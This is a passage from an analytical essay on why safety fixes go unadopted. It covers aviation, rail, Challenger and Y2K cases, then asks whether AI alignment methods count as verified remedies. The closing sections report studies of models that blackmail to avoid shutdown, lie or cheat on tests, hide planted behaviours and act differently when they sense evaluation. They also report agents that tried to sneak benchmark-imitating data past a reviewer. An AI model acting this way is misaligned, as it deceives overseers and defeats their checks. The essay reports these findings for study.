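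Investigators therefore had several candidate fixes, and the evidence for them is uneven. Keeping helicopters off that stretch of river while jets are landing across it hardly needs testing, because it removes the possibility of a collision there. The FAA closed the route to nearly all traffic within two days of the crash, so it clearly had the power to make this change. With separate controllers, one would have watched the seven airplanes and another the five helicopters, instead of one person watching all twelve. That would surely have helped, but nobody can show that it would have been enough to prevent the crash.

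Better cockpit alerts fall somewhere in between. Most airliners broadcast their position, and a receiver called ADS-B In lets a crew see the broadcasts of other aircraft. The NTSB calculated that a collision avoidance system using it could have first alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before impact. The older system on board warned them about 19 seconds before, and by design it gave no instructions to climb or descend at such low altitude. The calculation covers only when an alert would have sounded, so we can make only a reasonable guess about what two pilots turning at night would have done with the extra 40 seconds. The board now wants the receivers in every aircraft that has to broadcast, according to AVBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*. The Senate passed a similar bill, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025, but it was not yet law when the final report appeared in February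 2026.

Moving the route would have cost little in equipment, but it would have inconvenienced the Army and the officials those helicopters carry around the capital. The New Atlantis argues that the FAA was in no position to refuse them. The essay also fairly cautions that regulators receive more predictions of disaster than they can act on, and that the public mostly hears about the ones that came true.

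### Challenger, the hard case

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission under William Rogers traced the accident to a joint between two segments of the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Ignition opened the joint slightly, and the rings had to spring back within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas in, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

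People at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol knew of a hazard in the space shuttle's booster joints before the Challenger disaster. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the joint's design unacceptable in the late 1970s. Hot gas damaged one of the O-rings that sealed the joints on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. At the end of 1982, NASA stopped classing the second O-ring in each joint as a dependable backup. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, with the seals at 53°F, gas got past a first O-ring and left soot behind it. That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wrote to his management that a failure could kill people.

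Thiokol's engineers had also squeezed a ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart at about the speed of the opening joint, and measured how long the rubber took to regain contact. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it took 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they stopped the test.

The argument the night before the launch was less one-sided than this evidence suggests. The forecast put the seals at about 29°F. On a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or above, simply because no shuttle had flown colder. NASA's managers pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and that small-scale tests at 30°F had shown no leaks. Boisjoly believed the leak at 53°F was much worse, but he couldn't quantify the effect of temperature when they asked. Thiokol's managers asked for a break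 to confer, then overruled their engineers and recommended launch.

Boisjoly later told the commission that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that launching was unsafe. Normally they had to show that a flight was ready. The change decided the matter because nobody had flight data from below 53°F. That lack of data would normally have been a reason to wait, but here it left the engineers unable to prove that launching was unsafe.

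NASA's own records contained a better argument. The discussion that night covered the flights with damage, which had occurred at both low and high temperatures. Nobody had charted these together with the undamaged flights, as the commission later did. Of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or warmer, three had shown damage in these joints, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, three statisticians who reanalysed the data in 1989, estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure of the joints at 13% or more at 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F should be treated with caution because that temperature is well outside the range of the data.

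### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA kept flying with seals it knew were leaking. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argues that the engineers and managers who worked on the booster had gradually come to regard the damage as acceptable, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. She rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

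Engineers came to accept erosion of the shuttle's O-rings in steps. When a ring came back eroded in 1981, they rightly treated it as a departure from the design and investigated. The worst erosion on that flight was 0.053 inches deep, and in the laboratory a ring with a 0.095-inch cut still held. They concluded that there was a margin, wrote down their reasoning, and passed it up through the proper reviews. The next eroded ring didn't surprise them because the damage fell within what they had already accepted. When later damage was worse, they analysed it again and widened the acceptable range. Every flight that returned safely seemed to confirm the analysis.

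Nobody in Vaughan's account breaks a rule. She partly blames schedule and budget pressure, which people were so used to that they hardly noticed it, and partly the way information was lost as it moved up the organisation. Kroll and colleagues use Challenger as their standard example of such scattered knowledge. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, criticised the engineering logic. He wrote that the design did not allow for any erosion, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and it made no sense to compute a safety margin from it.

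The idea also fits the Potomac collision. A pilot wrote in 2013 that what would be alarming at any other airport had become common at Reagan National. Homendy's analysis describes the same attitude in the control tower, where leaving helicopter pilots to keep themselves clear of other aircraft had worked so many times that the controller expected it to work again.

This complicates the word "unadopted" in the argument about governance, because a fix can go unused for different reasons. A regulator may know of a remedy and decline to pay for it. But a team that has stopped seeing the hazard has not rejected any remedy, and giving it a better one may not help.

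### A new joint, or a warmer day

Redesigning the booster joint or not launching in the cold could have kept the Challenger crew alive. Accounts of Challenger as a disaster with a known fix tend not to distinguish between the two.

The redesign was still only a proposed fix. In July 1985 Thiokol had ordered steel for booster segments with an extra metal lip to limit how far the joint opened, but the segments were not ready by January 1986. After the accident NASA adopted the lip, added a third O-ring and heaters, and tested the new design by firing full-size boosters. The shuttle did not fly again until September 1988, 32 months after the accident. Nobody therefore had a verified remedy for the joint on the night of the conference call, so r in the model was well below 1.

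Waiting for warmer weather didn't require a fix for the joint. It would have delayed the launch by hours or a few days, and NASA postponed launches for weather all the time. Waiting therefore belongs more with the halt probability, h, than with adoption. It also requires weaker evidence, because you need only a decent reason to think the old joint might not work, rather than knowledge that a new one does.

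Challenger counts as an unadopted-fix disaster because waiting for a warmer day would probably have prevented it. But waiting would have protected only that flight. The commission named temperature as one of several factors in a faulty design, and seals had also suffered damage in mild weather. To remove the danger from the joint, NASA would have had to stop flying until it had a better one, which would have taken years rather than days. Challenger therefore does not show that a technical solution was available but unused.

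| | DC-10 door | Chatsworth | Reagan National | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had identified the hazard | FAA and manufacturer (1970), NTSB and Applegate (1972) | Railway regulators by 1922, NTSB from 1970 | Pilots from 1991, local controllers, helicopter operators | NASA engineers in the late 1970s, Thiokol engineers in 1985 |
| The fix | Support plate, then closed-loop lock; floor vents | Automatic braking | Moving or closing the route; better cockpit alerts | Waiting for warmth; a redesigned joint |
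| Evidence before the disaster | Force test on the handle; lock bulletin issued October 1973 | Decades of service on some lines | Flight tracks and near-miss data | Bench tests on cold rubber; no proven new joint |
| Cost | Small repair, bad publicity | About $10–13 billion over 20 years | Longer helicopter trips; new receivers for alerts | Hours or days to wait; 32 months to redesign |
| Who could require it | FAA | Federal Railroad Administration, Congress | FAA | NASA |
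| Why it was missing | FAA settled for voluntary bulletins; factory left out the plate | Regulator put costs far above benefits | FAA did not act on data or local warnings | Disputed data; engineers had to prove danger |
| Delay before the disaster | Nearly 21 months after Windsor | 38 years after the NTSB's first recommendation | Over 30 years after early pilot reports | One night for the launch; about six months after Boisjoly's memo |
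| Deaths | 346 | 25 | 67 | 7 |

The four cases differ. Automatic braking is the best example of a verified fix, but it also had the most defensible reason for delay. For the DC-10, a cheap partial fix was available first and a good one later. At Reagan National, the hazard and the simplest measure against it were both obvious, but the technical measures are harder to judge. All four failures are well documented, but that does not show how typical they are.

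### What made the fixes checkable

Even Challenger's engineers could reproduce the failure on a bench. McDonnell Douglas could too, with a door and 120 pounds of force. During the commission's hearings, Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring in a clamp, dropped it in a glass of ice water and showed that it was slow to recover its shape. The experiment was crude and didn't show what a whole booster would do, but anyone who doubted it could repeat it at home. When engineers can reproduce a failure like this, they can put a proposed fix through the same test, and people who distrust each other can agree on whether it passed.

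The problems also changed little over time. A DC-10 door worked the same way in 1974 as in 1972, and engineers had no reason to expect a different mechanism the next year. The 130 aircraft in service shared one basic design, so what engineers learned from one door was useful for the rest. Train drivers missed red signals in 1969 for much the same reasons as in 2008. However, the Turkish aircraft had badly adjusted pins, and booster segments changed shape slightly with each use, which is partly why the data on the seals were so hard to interpret. But these were measurable variations in known objects.

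Finally, the equipment could not behave differently because it was being tested. A latch closes or fails to close whether or not an inspector is there. People can misreport their work or change their behaviour when watched, and the investigations contain many examples. Somebody at the factory recorded that a plate had been fitted when it had not, and investigators discovered this only because they could examine the door itself. Metrolink banned drivers from using phones in the cab. Supervisors could check that a driver knew the rule, but he could put the phone away whenever one of them rode along. By contrast, an engineer can test automatic brakes by sending a train towards a red signal without braking.

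## How often recommended safety fixes are adopted

In the model, the value of governance work depends partly on a, the probability that a fix is adopted. A list of disasters is a poor guide to this probability because when an institution adopts a fix that works, there is usually no accident for investigators to write up. The list therefore includes fixes whose neglect led to disaster but omits most of those that were adopted and worked, a bias statisticians call selection on the outcome.

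An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose experts recommend one fix for each of 1,000 hazards, and institutions adopt 800 of the fixes. Each hazard leads to disaster 5% of the time without its fix and 0.1% of the time with it. On average, the 200 hazards without fixes then cause 10 disasters, and the 800 with fixes cause 0.8. About 93% of the disasters involve a fix that was recommended but not adopted, although institutions adopted 80% of the fixes.

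With the same two disaster rates, very different levels of adoption produce much the same list:

| Fixes adopted | Disasters per 1,000 hazards | Share that are unadopted-fix disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.2 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 25.5 | 98% |
| 80% | 10.8 | 93% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 72% |

Disaster reports alone don't show how often institutions adopt recommended fixes, because nearly every report would include a neglected fix whether institutions ignored one-fifth of all recommendations or four-fifths. Estimating the adoption rate from these reports would also require knowing how often disaster follows when a recommendation is adopted and when it is ignored, which means counting the cases where nothing happened. It is easier to start from the recommendations and count how many were adopted, as a few public bodies do.

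### Recommendations by accident investigators

The NTSB tracks each of its recommendations until it closes the file, which usually takes several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The board counts a recommendation as accepted if it finds the response good enough, and it sometimes accepts an alternative to what it asked for. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* gives a rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with very little change in between. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gives almost 82% for the more than 12,100 recommendations the board had issued since 1967, so the yearly rates appear to be cumulative, which means a few bad years would hardly change them.

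The NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That means 90% of closures were acceptable, but the figure excludes recommendations that are still open. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were open with responses that the NTSB considered unacceptable, including 62 to the road-safety regulator, 60 to the FAA and 38 to the Federal Railroad Administration. The 90% figure therefore makes agencies look more compliant than they are, because an agency can resist a recommendation for a decade while it stays open. But this backlog built up over years, so comparing it with one year's closures would exaggerate how often agencies refuse.

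In 2025, the NTSB closed 84% of its recommendations to federal agencies and the Coast Guard as acceptable, including 9 of 15 to the FAA, compared with 94% of those to everyone else. These are small numbers from one year, but the difference makes sense because a regulator often has to write a rule for a whole industry, while other recipients may have much less to do. For example, one recommendation that the NTSB lists as adopted in 2025 was for a trade association to tell its members about a fire on a passenger vessel in Boston Harbor and related precautions.

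Journalists who looked at single regulators found lower rates. InvestigateTV and the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that the board had closed as unacceptable, or replaced after a later crash, nearly 25% of the recommendations made to the FAA since 2000. For railways, *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports a journalism centre's finding that the regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations, or 6%, against 82% for all recipients since 1967. These figures can both be accurate, because recent recommendations have had less time to be adopted and a count weighted towards unresolved recommendations will show a lower rate.

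### Government auditors and public inquiries

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had issued five years earlier, according to Legis1 (2026). This rate is easier to interpret than the NTSB's because agencies had about the same time to act on each recommendation. But many of GAO's recommendations concern money and management, so they are less direct evidence about physical safety.

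The adoption rate also varies by subject. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report 2025* puts it at about 84% for more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations made since 2010, but at only "over half" for 484 recommendations on the COVID-19 pandemic made since 2020. The pandemic recommendations are newer, which probably explains part of the gap.

GAO marks some open recommendations as priorities. Its *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) reports that the Treasury had 34 of these in June 2024 and implemented four over the following year or so. Legis1 reports that NASA made no progress in a year on any of its four. The list omits recommendations that agencies adopted quickly, so these figures alone don't show that agencies neglect the most important advice. Studying only disasters creates the same selection problem. Even allowing for that, the Treasury's pace is slow. If agencies implemented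 four in 34 of the remaining recommendations each year, they would finish a little under half of such a list in five years.

British public inquiries, which ministers set up after events that cause public concern, have a weaker record, based on the limited tracking available. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) examined ten that had finished since 2005, eight of which made 620 recommendations in total. The government accepted 45%, accepted another 33% partly, in principle or subject to wider reform, rejected 7% and gave no clear response to 15%.

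Those are promises, and departments may not keep them. The National Audit Office found that no organisation was responsible for checking whether departments had carried them out. It also found that since 2014 the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Justice had committed to several improvements in how inquiries are run and had made none of them.

The Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) makes the same complaint six years later. The government doesn't have to act on an inquiry's report or give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, and the inquiry can't press for action because it ceases to exist when it reports. Members heard in a House of Lords debate on the committee's work, *Public Inquiries* (2025), that parliamentary select committees had reviewed implementation for only six of 68 inquiries since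 1990. With so few reviewed, nobody can give a reliable adoption rate for those 35 years.

The government has since begun to publish its progress on inquiries that reported from 2024 onwards, including the one into the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people. In February 2026, the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* (2026) listed 12 of 61 recommendations as complete. By September, two years after the inquiry's final report, 30 were complete, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). These included 9 of the 13 recommendations for the fire and rescue services, but only 9 of the 28 for the construction industry. FPA's *Government issues latest Grenfell Inquiry progress report* (2026) reports that the government expects to finish everything by the end of 2029, because some actions need new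 legislation.

The American figures suggest that institutions eventually adopt most of the safety advice they receive, perhaps three-quarters or more, and are slower with advice that requires new rules for an industry. These figures are probably too high as estimates of a, because a remedy has to arrive in time and they ignore delay. Positive train control would now count as a success, but it came too late for the 25 people killed at Chatsworth. Also, the NTSB and public inquiries mostly make recommendations after something has gone wrong, when the public is paying attention and nobody can say that the danger is imaginary, so advice about a disaster that has not happened yet may be adopted less often.

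### Warnings in hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew about. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read how the war had ended, each with a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate, or a stalemate followed by a peace settlement. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

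Students who read no ending gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. Students who read one of the other endings also rated that ending as more likely, although at most one ending could be true. Students also thought that facts pointing towards the ending they had read were more relevant. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, or as other students who did not know it would, but they still could not ignore it.

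He and Ruth Beyth also tested memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of possible events. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

When investigators judge that a neglected measure would probably have prevented a disaster, they already know that the disaster occurred, so the measure may look more obviously necessary than it did beforehand. Documents from the time partly protect against this. For example, Dan Applegate wrote his warning about the DC-10's doors in 1972, so the evidence of his concern doesn't depend on his memory.

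Even a genuine early warning doesn't show that ignoring it was unreasonable. In the invented example, 190 of the 200 neglected fixes lead to no disaster. Engineers may have written equally urgent memos about all 200, but only the ten that preceded disasters would become famous. The New Atlantis raised this problem about the complaints at Reagan National Airport. Judging a regulator fairly would require knowing how many similar warnings it received, how many were not followed by a disaster, and what it would have cost to act on all of them.

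Acting on a warning that proves false can do harm. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu, and the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the vaccinations in December, after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. If the pandemic had arrived and officials had done nothing, the death at Fort Dix would now be a standard example of an ignored warning.

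### The Year 2000 repairs

Many institutions acted on warnings about the Year 2000 problem. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. *Y2K*, a post on what the episode might teach people worried about AI, draws on an account by Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led consulting teams on the repairs.

The best evidence for the danger came from tests, which a company could run by setting its clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system let nobody in or out and the time clocks stopped working. The computers at a Swedish nuclear plant could not recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the fault would have disabled its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles.

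Companies also had strong reasons to act. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve accounts without proof that critical systems would work. Visa prepared to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until they complied. A bank that skipped the repairs would also have been the first to suffer, because its own systems would have failed.

Some things still went wrong. Fifteen reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, and credit card systems rejected valid cards. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. But the failures did not spread between systems, and the predictions of mass deaths proved wrong.

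People have disagreed ever since about how much the repairs prevented. Sceptics point out that countries and companies that did little also had few problems. Thomas replies that latecomers benefited from other people's spending. Suppliers had already corrected much of the software and equipment they used, and repairs had become much cheaper. In 1996 experts put the cost at one or two dollars per line of code and expected it to pass four dollars by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few cents.

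Thomas's reply explains how a late starter could catch up, which weakens the sceptics' comparison, but it does not show how much harm would have occurred if nobody had repaired anything. The tests are better evidence, and they support a middle position. A great many systems would have failed, some of them important, but a failure such as a locked car factory is far less serious than millions of deaths. Hindsight may also have made the danger look smaller than it was, just as it makes the danger look larger after a disaster. Whichever side is right about the harm, institutions in many countries adopted a tedious and expensive fix before a fixed deadline, and a collection made up only of disasters would omit that success.

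### When everyone has to adopt

The Year 2000 repairs did not have to reach every computer. A video rental shop's unrepaired computer could charge a customer $91,250 for a late film without endangering anyone else's systems. For hazards like this, the average adoption rate is a useful measure because harm rises roughly in proportion to the number of people who don't adopt the fix.

The general adoption rate is much too optimistic a guide when a single holdout can cause the whole disaster. Suppose that five developers could each build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 0.8 chance of applying the remedy in time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five apply it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. With ten developers, it is about 0.11. Each of the five developers would need a chance of about 0.96 to bring their joint chance up to 0.8, and that is far higher than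 any of the general rates from the NTSB or GAO.

For the same average chance of complying, all five developers are less likely to comply if their individual chances differ. If four careful developers each have a 0.95 chance and a careless one has a 0.2 chance, the average is still 0.8, but the chance that all five comply is only 0.16 if they decide independently, compared with 0.33 when each has a 0.8 chance. Dependence between their decisions can raise or lower the joint chance. A single law binding all of them could bring it close to 0.8, since they would comply or fail to comply together. A race could bring it below 0.33 if each developer that accepts a delay gives its rivals more to gain by refusing.

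This calculation supports the case for governance better than the disasters do. If adoption work and technical work cost the same and there is no prospect of a halt, adoption work comes first only if r is above 0.8 when a is 0.8, but it comes first whenever r is above 0.33 when a is 0.33. If a halt is possible, technical work comes first only when a is above about 0.62, and 0.33 is well below that. Small improvements by each developer also combine into a larger one, since raising all five from 0.8 to 0.85 raises the joint chance from 0.33 to 0.44. However, the result depends heavily on how many developers could build the dangerous system and how much they influence each other, and aviation and railway statistics don't measure either.

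The usual adoption rates also come from institutions that could still make fixes after a disaster. Many of the changes the NTSB counts as accepted were made after people had died, as were the compulsory repairs to the DC-10. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes severe but recoverable disasters from permanent ones, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human influence over the future. If the first serious failure of a misaligned system were permanent, only fixes adopted before it could help.

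Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against treating evidence of severe disruption from AI as evidence of a permanent catastrophe, because each step from one to the other needs its own argument. How much to lower an ordinary adoption rate therefore depends on whether humanity would get a second try, and Casper and Shapira disagreed about that.

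## Whether any alignment method counts as a verified remedy

Institutions can adopt a safety fix only if one is available. The remedy probability, r, depends both on researchers finding a remedy that works and on others recognising that it works. Working remedies were fairly easy to recognise for the DC-10's latches and for automatic brakes, because engineers could reproduce the failures on equipment that hardly changed and did not react to being tested.

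Most alignment methods that companies now use are forms of training. A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text. Its developers then train it on examples of good behaviour, or reward the answers that human raters or another AI model prefer. They increasingly use other AI models to check whether this training worked.

### How automated auditing works

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, calls automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one, in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. In automated auditing, one model tries to get the model under test to misbehave in a given scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming humans. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it.

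Anthropic's open-source tool Petri lets anyone run such audits. One developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using it with 16 scenarios covering four kinds of misbehaviour. The auditor simulated every tool and service for up to 60 turns, and could return to an earlier point and try again. The judge graded each audit from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning the model fully carried out the misbehaviour. The published rate was the share of audits graded 7 or higher. For the developer's own model, the whole score for making itself persist without permission came from one scenario. Its score for tampering came from reading a protected answer key after it had already worked out the answers.

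A high score is good evidence of a problem, because anyone with the transcript can see what the model did. A low score is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this auditor, in these scenarios, seldom got the model to do anything this judge marked as serious. A low score is more reassuring if the audit catches a larger share of failures.

Suppose an audit finds ten failures in 1,000 conversations. If it catches half of all failures, there were about 20, but if it catches one in twenty, there were about 200. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) formalizes this problem. Auditors who know their catch rate can correct for the failures they miss, but without it the result is only an upper limit on how aligned the model is. The exception is an audit that estimates a success rate from a sample, which can make a model look worse than it is if the sample contains the hardest cases. If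 auditing gets worse as models grow, the audited score can stay level while true alignment falls towards zero, but if auditing improves, the gap between the two can close.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting the flaws themselves. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Others give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treat everyone else normally. A second round of training taught the models not to disclose these behaviours.

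An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each version and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
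|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated prompts in which the model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts in which the model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts in which the model must continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, although the investigator knew there was something to find. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Across all the tools, it averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage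 points for the hardest group. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group future models will resemble.

These figures may understate what auditors can do. The investigator was a small model, and Petri ran with its standard scenarios, which nobody had written for these 14 behaviours. People did better in an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. But narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces inside a model, so a flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training could be harder to spot.

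There has been progress since. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), from November, reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and much more often than an unmodified model did. This screening makes the test fair, but it also means the perfect score covers only flaws that are obvious once somebody asks the right question.

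### Falling misalignment scores

In early 2025, Leike was worried because companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Most of the models he lists would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about his concerns, but he says later events did not bear it out.

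The audit scores improved over the next six months. Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike stresses that the remedies were simple. His colleagues addressed agentic misalignment, which includes the blackmail, by adding some training examples, some reinforcement learning tasks and some artificial data for the system that assigns rewards. He reports that the rate of agentic misalignment has been "essentially 0" in every model since Sonnet 4.5.

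Leike's team helped produce the results he is judging, but he supports the trend with fixed tests and users' impressions as well as audits. Models from rival companies improved too, which makes it less likely that Anthropic simply tuned its models to its own auditor. The trend is good evidence that developers can remove a fault once they have seen it.

### Ten failures and automated researchers

The best evidence that some alignment methods count as verified remedies comes from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

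For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed training methods. They tried each method on a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw its score on three to five benchmarks, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored the methods and disqualified any that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues also kept back one benchmark per fault that the agents did not know about.

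The top method beat the untreated model on that hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The selected methods also did better in almost every Petri audit comparison, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with people favors the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method but no chance to test and revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Results on deception were also unusually good. On sycophancy, in single runs that tested which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

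Even so, this comes close to the kind of evidence engineers had about the DC-10's doors. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, and outsiders can download the small models, reproduce each fault and check whether the treatment reduces it. It is reasonable to say that partial remedies exist for several specific faults in small models, and that outsiders can verify them.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's research blog, makes a broader claim in its title than the paper does, since the paper's title drops "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" failures. The agents need a benchmark to improve on, so they can't work on a fault that nobody has noticed. When the agents trained against one benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also did not check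 whether the fixes last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the source of the faults that worried Leike.

They also tried the approach on one much larger model, an early version of Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly less capable, spent about 60 hours devising training data for it. About 2,400 examples raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Petri supplied both the target that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve and the final score, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because they do not have the early version.

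A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark and tried to get that data past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts were among the reported methods. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

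### Evaluation awareness

An O-ring is as stiff in a laboratory as on a launch pad at the same temperature, but a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use because its input can contain clues that the situation is artificial. A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

Models' ability to recognize tests tends to grow with training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. Anthropic looks for the same thing with tools that read its models' internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user cheema collects the company's figures for the share of audits in which a model internally treated the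 situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The rate was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

Those figures do not show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The company still rates the risk of misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

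A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line only reduced the previous version's rate, that of Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it holds up, a low cheating rate on an obvious test of honesty is poor evidence about what Fable 5.2 does elsewhere.

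*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model scored close to zero for misalignment but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not trust its own results, a problem that does not arise when inspecting aircraft doors.

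Leike has evidence on the other side. Anthropic removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The model became less aware of them and also less misaligned, whereas a model that had only been pretending to be aligned should have looked more misaligned. He concludes that evaluation awareness has some effect but a minor one compared with the progress since early 2025. He was writing about the models of that time, though, and said he could not speak for other companies' models.

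Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared a test of whether models heed warnings with similar situations in real use of the company's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Performance seemed to depend heavily on what a model thought was being tested. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that models always behave better when tested.

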